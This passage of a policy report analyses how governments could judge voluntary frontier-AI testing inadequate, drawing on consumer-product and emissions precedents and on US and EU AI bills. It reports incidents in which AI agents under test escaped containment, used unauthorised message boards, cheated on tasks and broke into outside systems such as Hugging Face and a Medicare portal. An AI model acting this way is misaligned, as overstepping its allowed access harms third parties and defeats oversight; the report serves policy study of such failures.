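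AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. But nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. The agents' first unsanctioned actions came four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and two days after Anthropic halted its own cyber tests. Anthropic did not publish its reasons until 30 July. A duty to warn other testers immediately might have helped, although OpenAI's public warning had not been enough to prevent the incident.

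### Why a duty to test before release would have missed these breaches

All four cases arose during tests or internal evaluations. A law that only required developers to test models before release would not have prevented them. It might have made such breaches more common, because it would have required more tests of dangerous capabilities, often with safeguards switched off.

Required tests could still have helped indirectly. If testers had found one model prone to attacking outside targets, its developer would have had a strong reason to contain the next model better. But the developer would have had to act on the finding before it began training or testing the next model, when a deadline tied to public release might still have been months away.

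To address these breaches directly, a legal duty would have to apply from the first test in which a model can use tools, even if it is a research model that will never be sold. The duty would cover containment, live monitoring and the power to stop a run. The same standards should apply to outside evaluators and to AISI. The number of test runs is public for only two of the cases, and an exemption for government testers would have left out the one with the higher rate of unsanctioned actions.

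### What the disclosures say about voluntary testing

On a favourable reading, the voluntary system worked in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic then urged other companies to do the same. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations. Two had not noticed, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third, so it could probably have kept quiet. AISI also published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes. No British law required the developers to publish their findings.

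Critics can point to how much control the companies had over what outsiders learned and when. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed its involvement. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and their attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The terms of their review also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned fixes.

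The inquiry was still valuable. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their reasoning, and the investigators took no payment. Greenblatt called this an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was less impressed and wanted neutral investigators with the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board. If companies would not agree to such investigations, the commenter wanted the law to require them.

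The Medicare case is harder to reconcile with the favourable reading. When OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, it had already recorded the Medicare breach two weeks earlier, but it did not tell Australia until two weeks later. On 16 September it published six other cases under a new reporting framework and left out the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI put cases affecting third parties on a slower track for security reasons. Security can justify keeping a weakness from the public until someone has fixed it, but not keeping it from the system's owner.

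Separating the time a company took to discover a breach from the time it took to report it makes the comparison fairer:

| Case | From breach to discovery | From discovery to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days | about 1 day, though Hugging Face already knew of the attack |
| Anthropic, earliest breach | at least 85 days | 3 days |
| OpenAI and Medicare | up to 54 days | at least 29 days |
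| AISI | up to 3 days | no date published |

Anthropic took at least as long after the breach to warn its earliest victim as OpenAI took to warn Australia. But Anthropic reported quickly once it knew, while OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare case even after it knew. Better monitoring would help companies discover breaches sooner, and a reporting deadline would make them disclose what they find sooner.

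The favourable reading shows that companies sometimes disclose failures they could have hidden. But a minister who relies on a voluntary system also needs to know that when companies report nothing, nothing serious has happened. That was not true in 2026. On 10 July, a minister would have known about none of these cases, although agents had already breached the Medicare portal and, in Anthropic's tests, at least one organisation. Neither company was necessarily hiding anything on that date, since neither had yet looked properly, but the public was still uninformed.

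### Why waiting for a disaster is a poor test

A government could decide to legislate only after voluntary testing had failed to prevent serious harm. This can be sensible when harms are frequent and minor, because a few cases do limited damage and lawmakers learn what the problem is before they write rules. But when the possible harm is a rare disaster, a clean record is very little evidence that the testing works.

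The ceiling given earlier for the whole industry is a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an event that kills 50 or more people. If the real risk were 100 times higher, at 1 in 50 a year, the chance of ten years without such an event would still be (1 − 1/50)¹⁰, or about 82%, compared with 99.8% at the ceiling. A minister who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should therefore still put the chance of the higher one at about 45% after a decade without such an event.

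In practice the record would be even weaker evidence, because most of that decade would cover models far weaker than the latest ones. If the disaster did happen, at least 50 people would have died before the government had its evidence.

A near miss, an event that breached a safeguard but caused little or no harm, provides evidence much sooner. It shows which barrier failed and what protection remained. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The attack showed that agents could escape a developer's test environment and get into another company's systems.

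Near misses also have limits as evidence. No one knows how many breaches of this kind would occur for every disaster, so we can't calculate a yearly risk of mass deaths from a count of them. The agents in these cases were mostly trying to complete or cheat on a task. Their behaviour is good evidence about containment, but weak evidence about whether a terrorist could get help with a pathogen.

### How counting near misses can punish honesty

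The number of near misses a company reports depends on how many occur, how many it notices and how many it admits to. Suppose two companies have these records over a year:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that occurred | 20 | 40 |
| Share the company detected | 90% | 25% |
| Share of detected breaches it reported | all | half |
| Breaches reported | 18 | 5 |

Company B had twice as many breaches, but a league table of reported breaches would make it look more than three times safer. If Company A improved its monitoring, its ranking would get worse. A fixed number of reports would also be a bad trigger for legislation. If Parliament had promised to legislate after three reported breaches in a year, Anthropic's post of 30 July would have met that threshold by itself. That would have given the next company a reason not to search its records, and its competitors a reason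 to discourage the search.

The count can also depend on the unit. Anthropic counted its six runs as three incidents, while the OECD's monitor has a single entry for all six. AISI declared one incident for 19 actions across 10 runs.

A better record would include the number of runs each company checked and how it checked them. Without those details, a company that found three breaches in 141,006 runs could look worse than one that found none because it checked nothing. The record would also show whether the company or an outsider found each breach, how long the company took to report it, and whether the same weakness had caused problems before. Officials could reasonably treat a first report as useful information and a repeat of a known failure as evidence against the company.

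Companies also have to expect that hiding a breach will cost them more than reporting it. Suppose that reporting a breach would cost a company £1 million, and that the company thinks outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it otherwise. It would have a financial reason to report only if being caught would cost it more than £10 million. Inspections that raised the chance of discovery to 50% would lower that threshold to £2 million.

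Australia is preparing a reporting duty that would give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The protection would need limits, or a careless company could avoid penalties for each breach by reporting it promptly. It could cover the breach a company reports but leave the company liable for ignoring earlier warnings, as OpenAI did before its agents reached Hugging Face.

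## Legal tests for finding a voluntary system inadequate

A minister can use incident reports and yearly figures to judge how well voluntary testing is working, but not to decide how badly it must work before Parliament should replace it. Narayan's statement of August 2026 did not set that threshold. Other authorities, and an earlier British government, have set conditions for replacing voluntary systems for AI, household products, appliances and cars. A voluntary system could pass some of these tests and still leave the public exposed to a catastrophe.

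### Britain's conditions of February 2024

The most detailed British list is in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a consultation response that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published in February 2024. The government expected every country to legislate on AI eventually, but thought that binding rules made too early could miss the real risks, go out of date or stifle innovation. It would consider such rules for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models only if ministers concluded that:

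- existing measures against the risks were no longer adequate;
- they could not be sufficiently confident that "all relevant parties" would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- they had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks;
- those measures would reduce the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

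The condition about "all relevant parties" is strict on industry. Read literally, it is met as soon as ministers doubt one important developer. They need only lack confidence in the voluntary measures, not prove that the measures have failed. But ministers must also be confident that a new law would work, so a minister who was unsure about both the voluntary system and the law could do nothing and still be following the policy. Even if every condition were met, the government would only be committed to considering legislation.

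Ministers themselves would decide whether the voluntary system was inadequate, with no deadline and no specified evidence. The government said a voluntary approach would be harder to rely on if commercial pressure pulled companies away from the public good or if more firms built highly capable models. It also planned to consult on metrics for its whole approach to AI regulation. A favourable report from AISI could not settle the question, because the government said AISI would not designate any system as "safe" and doubted that existing techniques could justify that label.

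The response listed "When should the government and regulators intervene?" among its open questions. The law firm Cooley, in *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, expected an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024. Labour won the general election that July. The conditions were government policy, not law, so a new government could drop them without a repeal by Parliament.

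### How the EU judged its code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice is one way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) calls the Code key to putting the Act into effect and notes the heated discussions around it. The Act therefore needed a fallback in case the Code was late or weak.

Article 56(9), reproduced in *Article 56 codes of practice*, required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025. If the Code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office judged it inadequate, the European Commission could set common rules itself through implementing acts, which are binding, detailed measures that a committee of member states votes on. The Act uses the word "may", so even a finding of inadequacy would not have forced the Commission to act.

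The finding is based mainly on the text of the Code. Under Article 56(6), as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, the AI Office and a board of member states' representatives assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. They must publish their assessment and regularly monitor whether the code achieves its objectives. The initial test does not depend on how many companies sign, so Meta's announcement in July 2025 that it would not sign did not affect whether the Code met it.

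The Code was published on 10 July, 69 days after its May deadline. Its adequacy had not yet been assessed, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions on* (2025). The CCIA, an industry association, was already complaining that the Code placed a disproportionate burden on developers. The Commission and the board declared the Code adequate on 1 August, the day before the fallback date.

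Developers' duties also began to apply on 2 August. If the Commission had rejected the Code on 1 August, developers would have had new duties the next morning and no agreed way to meet them. The deadline produced a decision, but it also made approval much easier than rejection. The Act's wording seems to let the AI Office find the Code inadequate later, since the August date applies to finishing the Code, not to judging it. The duty to keep monitoring would also have little point if the Office could not do so.

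A finding of inadequacy would matter less in the EU than in Britain. Developers in the EU have binding duties whether or not the Code is adequate, and the Commission has separate powers over individual models. In Britain, a similar finding would be the argument for creating the first such duties.

### The American test for consumer products

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an independent agency, can set safety standards for household goods. But in section 2056(b) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, Congress requires it to rely on a voluntary standard if following that standard would "eliminate or adequately reduce" the risk and "substantial compliance" is likely. If the standard is too weak, or too few companies are likely to follow it, the CPSC can write a binding rule.

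The commissioners make this finding by majority vote and must include it in the rule. Section 2058 of the U.S. Code also requires them to take public comments, compare the rule's costs and benefits, and choose the least burdensome requirement that adequately reduces the risk. The CPSC has 12 months after the formal notice to propose a rule, then 60 days to issue a final one, but it can extend both periods for good cause. A rule normally takes effect within 180 days. The CPSC has no deadline for starting this process, but people can petition it to start, and it must give reasons for its answer.

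Congress also required the CPSC to monitor compliance with any voluntary standard it relies on. The CPSC can rely only on a standard that the responsible organisation has finally approved, so companies cannot hold off a rule by promising to write a standard later. Under a comparable rule for AI, ministers would judge the access that developers give now rather than the access they promise for their next model.

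### Why 90% compliance was too low for bunk beds

In December 1999, the CPSC issued a binding rule for bunk beds even though 90% or more of new beds may already have met the voluntary standard. Small children were suffocating after getting trapped in the beds' structure or between the bed and the wall. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Bunk Beds* (1999), the agency knew of 57 such deaths since January 1990 and estimated the true number at about 10 a year.

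The CPSC found that the voluntary standard failed both parts of the test. The standard allowed gaps at both ends of the guardrail on the wall side, and two children had died after slipping through such gaps. But the new rule differed little from the voluntary standard. By the CPSC's count, beds that met the voluntary standard would have prevented 39 of the 57 deaths, and beds that met the new rule 42.

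The argument over compliance mattered more. Following guidance from Congress, the CPSC counted complying beds rather than complying manufacturers. It refused to set a single percentage that would count as "substantial" for every product, because the number had to depend on the hazard. About 50,000 unsafe beds were still reaching the market each year, and many would stay in use for about 20 years, so a million could eventually be in people's homes. The victims were infants and toddlers who died while using the beds normally, and parents could do little to protect them.

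The CPSC also said it would tolerate more non-compliance when injuries are rarely fatal, when there are few manufacturers and they are stable, when the product takes a large investment to make, or when the hazard arises only after a further act, such as dropping a hairdryer into water. Frontier AI has some of these features, since few companies can build the models and an attacker has to misuse them. But the possible harm is far worse than the harm a bunk bed can cause, and most victims would not have chosen to use the product.

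The vote was two to one. Mary Sheila Gall, who voted against the rule, said that a mandatory standard "is not a magic wand that suddenly provides 100% compliance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Panel OKs Mandatory Bunk Bed Safety Standards*. Her point was serious because the CPSC itself believed that small workshops would always be a problem. The agency replied that those workshops would find a federal rule easier to understand, and that state and local governments would help find offenders. The West's largest bunk bed maker supported the rule and complained that non-compliant beds were everywhere. Companies that already pay to meet a voluntary standard have a good reason to want their competitors bound by it.

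The decision took a long time. The Consumer Federation of America (1999) had petitioned for a rule in 1986. The CPSC refused a petition in 1989, when the industry predicted that 90% of new beds would soon comply. A decade later, compliance was no higher than the predicted 90% and deaths had not declined. At 10 deaths a year, about 100 children died while the agency waited. The 1989 refusal might have been reasonable if the CPSC had set a date for checking the prediction.

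### A sound finding and a failed rule

Window blinds show what can go wrong after an agency correctly finds a voluntary standard inadequate. Young children can strangle on the cords. In 2022 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) decided that the industry's standard for custom-made blinds did not reduce this risk enough. It issued a rule that effectively banned long accessible cords, and the manufacturers sued.

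The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding that the voluntary standard for window coverings was inadequate. Writing for the court in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Pan (2023) called the finding clearly explained and well supported. For example, the standard relied on devices that buyers could leave uninstalled, and children had been hurt even where the devices were in place. The court also ruled that the commission could reasonably aim to eliminate the risk when the industry wanted only to reduce it, and that it did not have to assess the industry's revised standard while that was still a draft.

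But the court struck down the whole rule for other reasons. The CPSC had estimated the benefits from 209 deaths and near misses without publishing the incident reports, so the manufacturers could not challenge them. It had estimated costs largely from the prices of ready-made blinds, which are cheaper. It had also given companies 180 days to comply, relying on one manufacturer's comment against the advice of 401 other commenters and its own staff.

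British courts apply different law, but secret evidence would pose a similar problem. AISI's strongest reasons for calling voluntary testing inadequate might be in reports covered by non-disclosure agreements. The US court suggested that the CPSC could have removed private details and published the rest. A British minister would need a version of AISI's evidence that developers could answer in public.

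### The EU's 80% threshold for appliances

EU ecodesign law sets environmental requirements for goods such as household appliances. Manufacturers can sometimes avoid a binding measure by agreeing on their own requirements. A 2009 directive required the participating companies to represent a large majority of their sector, and guidelines issued in 2016 set the threshold at 80% of sales. The Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2024, made it a legal requirement that signatories account for at least 80% of the units placed on the EU market or put into service.

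The European Commission decides whether an agreement qualifies, using market data and other evidence that the companies supply. Besides meeting the coverage requirement, the agreement must improve products' environmental performance faster or more cheaply than binding rules would. The Commission lists a qualifying agreement as an alternative to those rules, but can take it off the list and regulate if it later falls short.

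The law sets a percentage but no deadline for the Commission to declare a failing agreement inadequate, and a deadline announced separately can be missed. In March 2020, the Commission gave printer makers six months to reach an ambitious agreement on printers and cartridges. It did not conclude until 2022 that their proposal fell short, and it then turned to regulation.

For energy use, an 80% threshold is sensible. If every appliance saves about the same amount of electricity, an agreement that covers 80% of them achieves about 80% of the possible savings, and the appliances outside the agreement don't reduce those savings.

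### The carmakers' missed target

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in the EU to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about 25% below the 1995 level. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same figure by 2009. The European Commission said it would propose a law if the European makers missed the target or made too little progress towards it.

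This was the clearest of the five tests. Everyone knew the target and the deadline year, and the Commission would make the finding from official measurements of new cars. An intermediate target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003 was supposed to give early warning, but it was too easy, and the European makers reached it ahead of time.

Across all makers, the average fell from 186 grams in 1995 to 163 in 2004, or about 2.6 grams a year. Reaching the target of 140 grams by 2008 would have required cuts of almost 6 grams a year. Equal yearly cuts from 1995 would have brought the average to 154 by 2004, so the industry was 9 grams behind with four years left. In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the voluntary approach had not done enough and announced that it would legislate. The 2008 average was about 154 grams, 10% above the target.

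Regulation 443/2009 followed in April 2009 and set an industry-wide average of 130 grams, gave each manufacturer its own target and phased the targets in between 2012 and 2015. A manufacturer that missed its target had to pay up to €95 for each excess gram on each car it sold. The first binding limits therefore took effect 14 years after the promise, even though the test was clear and the Commission announced its decision before the deadline.

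The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early. Between 2008 and 2013 it fell about twice as fast as it had under the voluntary agreement. The law probably caused much of the drop, but the recession also changed which cars people bought, and some of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars' real emissions were about 9% above the official figures in 2001 and about 40% above them by 2015.

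### Eight developers and one dangerous model

Suppose eight developers offer frontier models in Britain. Six of them, A to F, take part in voluntary testing and account for 85% of all use. G has 10% and H has 5%, and neither lets anyone test its models before release.

Seven of the developers, including G, each impose a 1 in 50,000 yearly risk of an event that kills 50 or more people. This is the equal share calculated earlier for ten developers under a ceiling of 1 in 5,000 for the whole industry. H has a capable model with weak safeguards, and its risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is:

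7/50,000 + 1/1,000 = 0.00114, or about 1 in 880 a year

That is 5.7 times the ceiling. H accounts for 88% of the risk but only 5% of the use. Even if testing removed all risk from the six participating developers, the total would still be more than five times the ceiling.

The five tests would treat this industry quite differently:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Britain, 2024 | Ministers could doubt that "all relevant parties" were taking effective measures. They would still have to show that existing powers were insufficient and that a new law would work. |
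| EU AI Act, Article 56 | G and H make no difference to whether the code's text covers the legal duties, which bind all eight developers anyway. |
| US consumer products | The voluntary system probably fails, because the remaining risk is severe and 85% may not count as substantial compliance. |
| EU ecodesign | The system passes on coverage, because 85% is above 80%. It could still fail on what it achieves. |
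| Carmakers' agreement | A limit on the average could hide the problem. Weighted by use, the average risk per developer is about 1 in 14,500, which would pass a limit of 1 in 10,000. |

Safe AI models cannot make up for a dangerous one, so an average does not work for them as it does for carbon dioxide. A gram of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever car emits it, so efficient cars can make up for inefficient ones. People planning an attack would look for a model that helped them, whatever its market share. The better the safeguards at the other seven developers, the more likely the attackers would be to end up using H's model.

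A coverage target can also lead officials to recruit the wrong company. If they persuaded G to join, coverage would rise to 95% but the total risk would hardly change. If they persuaded H instead, coverage would reach only 90%, but if testing then led H to cut its risk to 1 in 50,000, the total would fall to 1 in 6,250, which is below the ceiling.

A better criterion would require every developer whose model might be capable of causing a catastrophe to take part, whatever its market share, or to show in some other way that its model was below that level. If the other seven developers each had a risk of 1 in 50,000, H could have a risk of up to 3 in 50,000 before the industry exceeded the ceiling, so a small developer with a weak model could stay outside without making the system inadequate.

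In practice, officials would not know H's risk, because H refuses testing. They could examine its public model after release, but they could test it without safeguards only if H published the model for anyone to download. Until they had examined the model, they should record H as an unknown rather than assume it is safe or dangerous. A voluntary system with a large unknown has not been shown to protect the public, even if nothing has gone wrong.

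Gall's objection to the bunk bed rule also applies here. If H is based abroad and gives its model away, a British testing law might bind the six developers that already cooperate but not H. Ministers should therefore decide separately whether the voluntary system is inadequate and whether a law would do better. The 2024 conditions covered both questions but did not require ministers to publish an answer to either.

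### Fixed criteria or a minister's discretion

A government could fix its criteria in advance, as the EU did with its 80% threshold, or leave ministers to judge each case. With fixed criteria, companies know what they have to do. The carmakers knew in 1998 what would count as failure ten years later. If the test is whether ministers are "sufficiently confident", a developer cannot tell whether giving testers another week of access would be enough, and its investors cannot tell how likely a new law is.

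Fixed criteria also make it harder to put off a decision. Ministers usually have reasons to wait. Developers bring investment, a law takes up parliamentary time, and the people it would protect may never know they were in danger. The EU's date of 2 August 2025 forced a decision on the Code within weeks. The CPSC had no such date for bunk beds and took a decade to revisit its refusal. But a date helps only if action follows when it passes, and the printer makers' six months ended without a rule taking effect.

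The main argument for discretion is that companies will aim at whatever the government measures, as carmakers did when they designed for the laboratory test. AI developers could meet a coverage target by submitting all their minor models and holding back the important one, or by calling a major release an update. They could also give testers the required days of access but too little computing power to use the time well.

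Fixed criteria for AI can also become obsolete within months. The 2024 response proposed "dynamic thresholds" to decide which developers a future law would cover, based on the computing power used to train a model and on tests of its capabilities. Such thresholds need frequent revision, because developers learn to build more capable models with the same computing power, and models become too capable for the existing tests to measure. A threshold in an Act of Parliament would be slow to change. One in regulations or official guidance could change faster, but a reluctant minister could also weaken it more easily.

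The bunk bed case gives some support to both sides. The voluntary standard would have passed a fixed 80% compliance threshold in 1999, so the CPSC needed discretion to decide that 90% compliance was too low when infants were dying. The same discretion had let it accept the industry's forecast in 1989. Discretion in judging the evidence was valuable, but there was no benefit in letting the agency avoid reviewing it again.

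The government could therefore fix what triggers a review and when it must end, but leave the verdict to judgement. For example, a review could start automatically if a developer refused testing for a model above an agreed capability level, or if developers fixed less than a set share of serious findings. Whoever conducted it would have 90 days to publish a decision on whether the voluntary system was still adequate, with reasons and as much evidence as security allowed. Intermediate targets could follow a straight line to the final one, so that a shortfall like the carmakers' would show up years earlier.

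Developers would gain less from gaming such criteria, because staying just above a threshold would avoid only the automatic review, and the government could still start one for another reason. An outdated threshold would also do less damage, since a false alarm would at worst cause an unnecessary review. A minister determined not to legislate could still find the system adequate every time, but would have to give written reasons. If those reasons depended on a forecast, as the CPSC's did in 1989, whoever did the next review could check whether it had come true.

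## What triggers government action in frontier AI laws and bills

If a review found voluntary testing inadequate, lawmakers would still have to decide when an authority may step in. Existing laws and bills use four kinds of trigger: the size of the model or its developer, a dangerous capability, an incident, and a threat of imminent harm. As of early December 2026, the European Commission can have a model restricted or recalled. American state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish information and report incidents. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would let federal officials stop a release.

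### Laws in Europe and the American states

Under Articles 90 to 93 of the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Office can then demand documents from the developer. If the documents are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a serious risk, it can test the model or appoint experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. Finally, the Commission can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it.

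The Commission can require new safeguards if its tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act does not set that condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but it has no deadline for any step and no duty to act on an alert.

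California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place extra duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Neither act lets the state stop a release, so a developer could find a dangerous capability, publish its assessment, follow its own framework and still release the model. Illinois has passed SB 315, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists with the other two as a closely related frontier-safety statute.

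California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers a defence in some lawsuits as an incentive to have their AI models certified by private bodies that the state's attorney general had approved. A developer could decline certification and accept the greater legal risk.

### Bills and drafts in Congress

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would give developers more duties as they get larger (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need a public safety framework and a yearly outside audit. The very largest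 would have to hire a licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate.

The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The California and New York acts give no such standard. The bill's standard doesn't cap the risk, so a model with enormous expected benefits could carry a large risk of mass deaths and still meet it.

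Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, summarised a Politico report that by the end of that month Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The bill's July text would block new state duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

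Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to certain models before first releasing them and before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. The bill is with the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence.

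The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) dates from the same day as the FRONTIER Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It would require developers of the most capable models to maintain a working way to slow, suspend or shut down those models. According to aicentral's *Thinking Outside the Box*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps if a system was judged capable of catastrophic harm, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

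Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model unless they complied.

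Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic's representatives had been showing lawmakers a draft of the company's own AI safety bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft on 5 November.

Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal of 7 October is a framework, not a bill. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, NIST would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release. Senators have also discussed placing a duty of care on developers. Unless that duty came with a power to intervene, the usual trigger would be a lawsuit after someone had been hurt.

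Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills on frontier AI but describes their scope and timing as uncertain, because the president's party will not control Congress.

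The main laws and proposals compare as follows, with the FRONTIER Act in its July version:

| Law or proposal | Who is covered | What sets off action, and what must be shown | What the authority may do | If the authority is slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | An expert alert or the Office's own inquiry; measures must be necessary and appropriate | Demand documents, test, require safeguards, restrict or recall | The model stays available |
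| SB 53 and RAISE | Models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | An incident, or a breach of the developer's duties | Collect reports and seek fines | No release decision is pending |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger developers | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | The order lapses |
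| American AI Security Act | Models defined in Commerce Department rules | A planned release or substantial modification | Review the model and recommend changes | The developer may release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning $500 million a year from a model that cost over $100 million in computing to train | A judgement that the system is capable of catastrophic harm | Order the developer to slow, suspend or shut it down | The model keeps running |
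| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Ask a federal judge to halt the model | The model keeps running |

### Size

Size is the easiest trigger to apply because officials can tell who has duties without testing anything. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, and its accounts show what it earns and spends. Size limits also spare small companies. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte that tying coverage to research spending keeps the law off startups. The ATOMIC Act, a narrower bill on nuclear risks, covers companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*.

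But a model's danger depends only partly on its size. AISI's experiments with larger token budgets showed that a model can do much more when users let it work for longer, and this computing power does not count towards a training threshold. Developers also learn to get the same capability from less training. If building a dangerous hacking model takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today and that number halves every year, it will take 10²⁶ in two years, and the model will no longer exceed the threshold in most of the American proposals.

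The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to review the thresholds at least every two years, but only lets it raise them. The bill also tells officials to choose thresholds that cover every model and developer posing a catastrophic risk, which would be impossible if a model too small to meet the current thresholds became dangerous. The power to raise the threshold is still useful, because ordinary models may one day pass 10²⁶ operations without being especially capable, but the government should also be able to lower it.

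Other rules are more flexible. The cybersecurity agency CISA would revise the Kill Switch Act's thresholds every year. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The EU can treat a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities justify that.

A revenue threshold can exclude a company that should be covered. A laboratory that had spent $4 billion over three years on a single powerful model but had not yet sold anything would escape the extra duties in SB 53 because it had no revenue. It would also escape the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers, which require both revenue and spending. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), on which Anthropic based its draft, would cover the laboratory because of its spending. The framework applies to developers that train models with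 more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

### Capability

A capability trigger applies to a model because of what it can do. Cantwell's framework and Executive Order 14409 both use one, and the order's threshold depends on cyber capabilities. This kind of trigger is the closest to what the public needs protection from, since a cheap model that can shut down a power grid is as dangerous as an expensive one.

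Somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. A developer that tests carelessly, or with a small computing budget, might honestly but wrongly report that its model is below the threshold. A rule that applied only to capabilities the developer had found would give the developer a reason not to look for them.

Companies also need to know what the threshold is. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the government can publish the level of capability that triggers a review while keeping its test methods classified. De Mooy compares this to export controls, which have long had published limits on such things as the key length of encryption software. The comparison supports publishing the threshold, but a model's hacking ability is harder to measure than a key length, which an engineer can read from a product's design.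 The result of a hacking test depends on the tasks and on the tools and time the testers allow.

Models would also become too capable for whatever test a published threshold relied on, as they did for METR's tasks. A law could therefore describe the capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and let official guidance specify the current test for it. The legal duty would then stay the same when testers replaced tests that had become too easy.

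### Incidents

Officials can act on an incident without having to forecast it, because it has already happened. But how useful this trigger is depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and Anthropic's framework has the same condition. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so under either text OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

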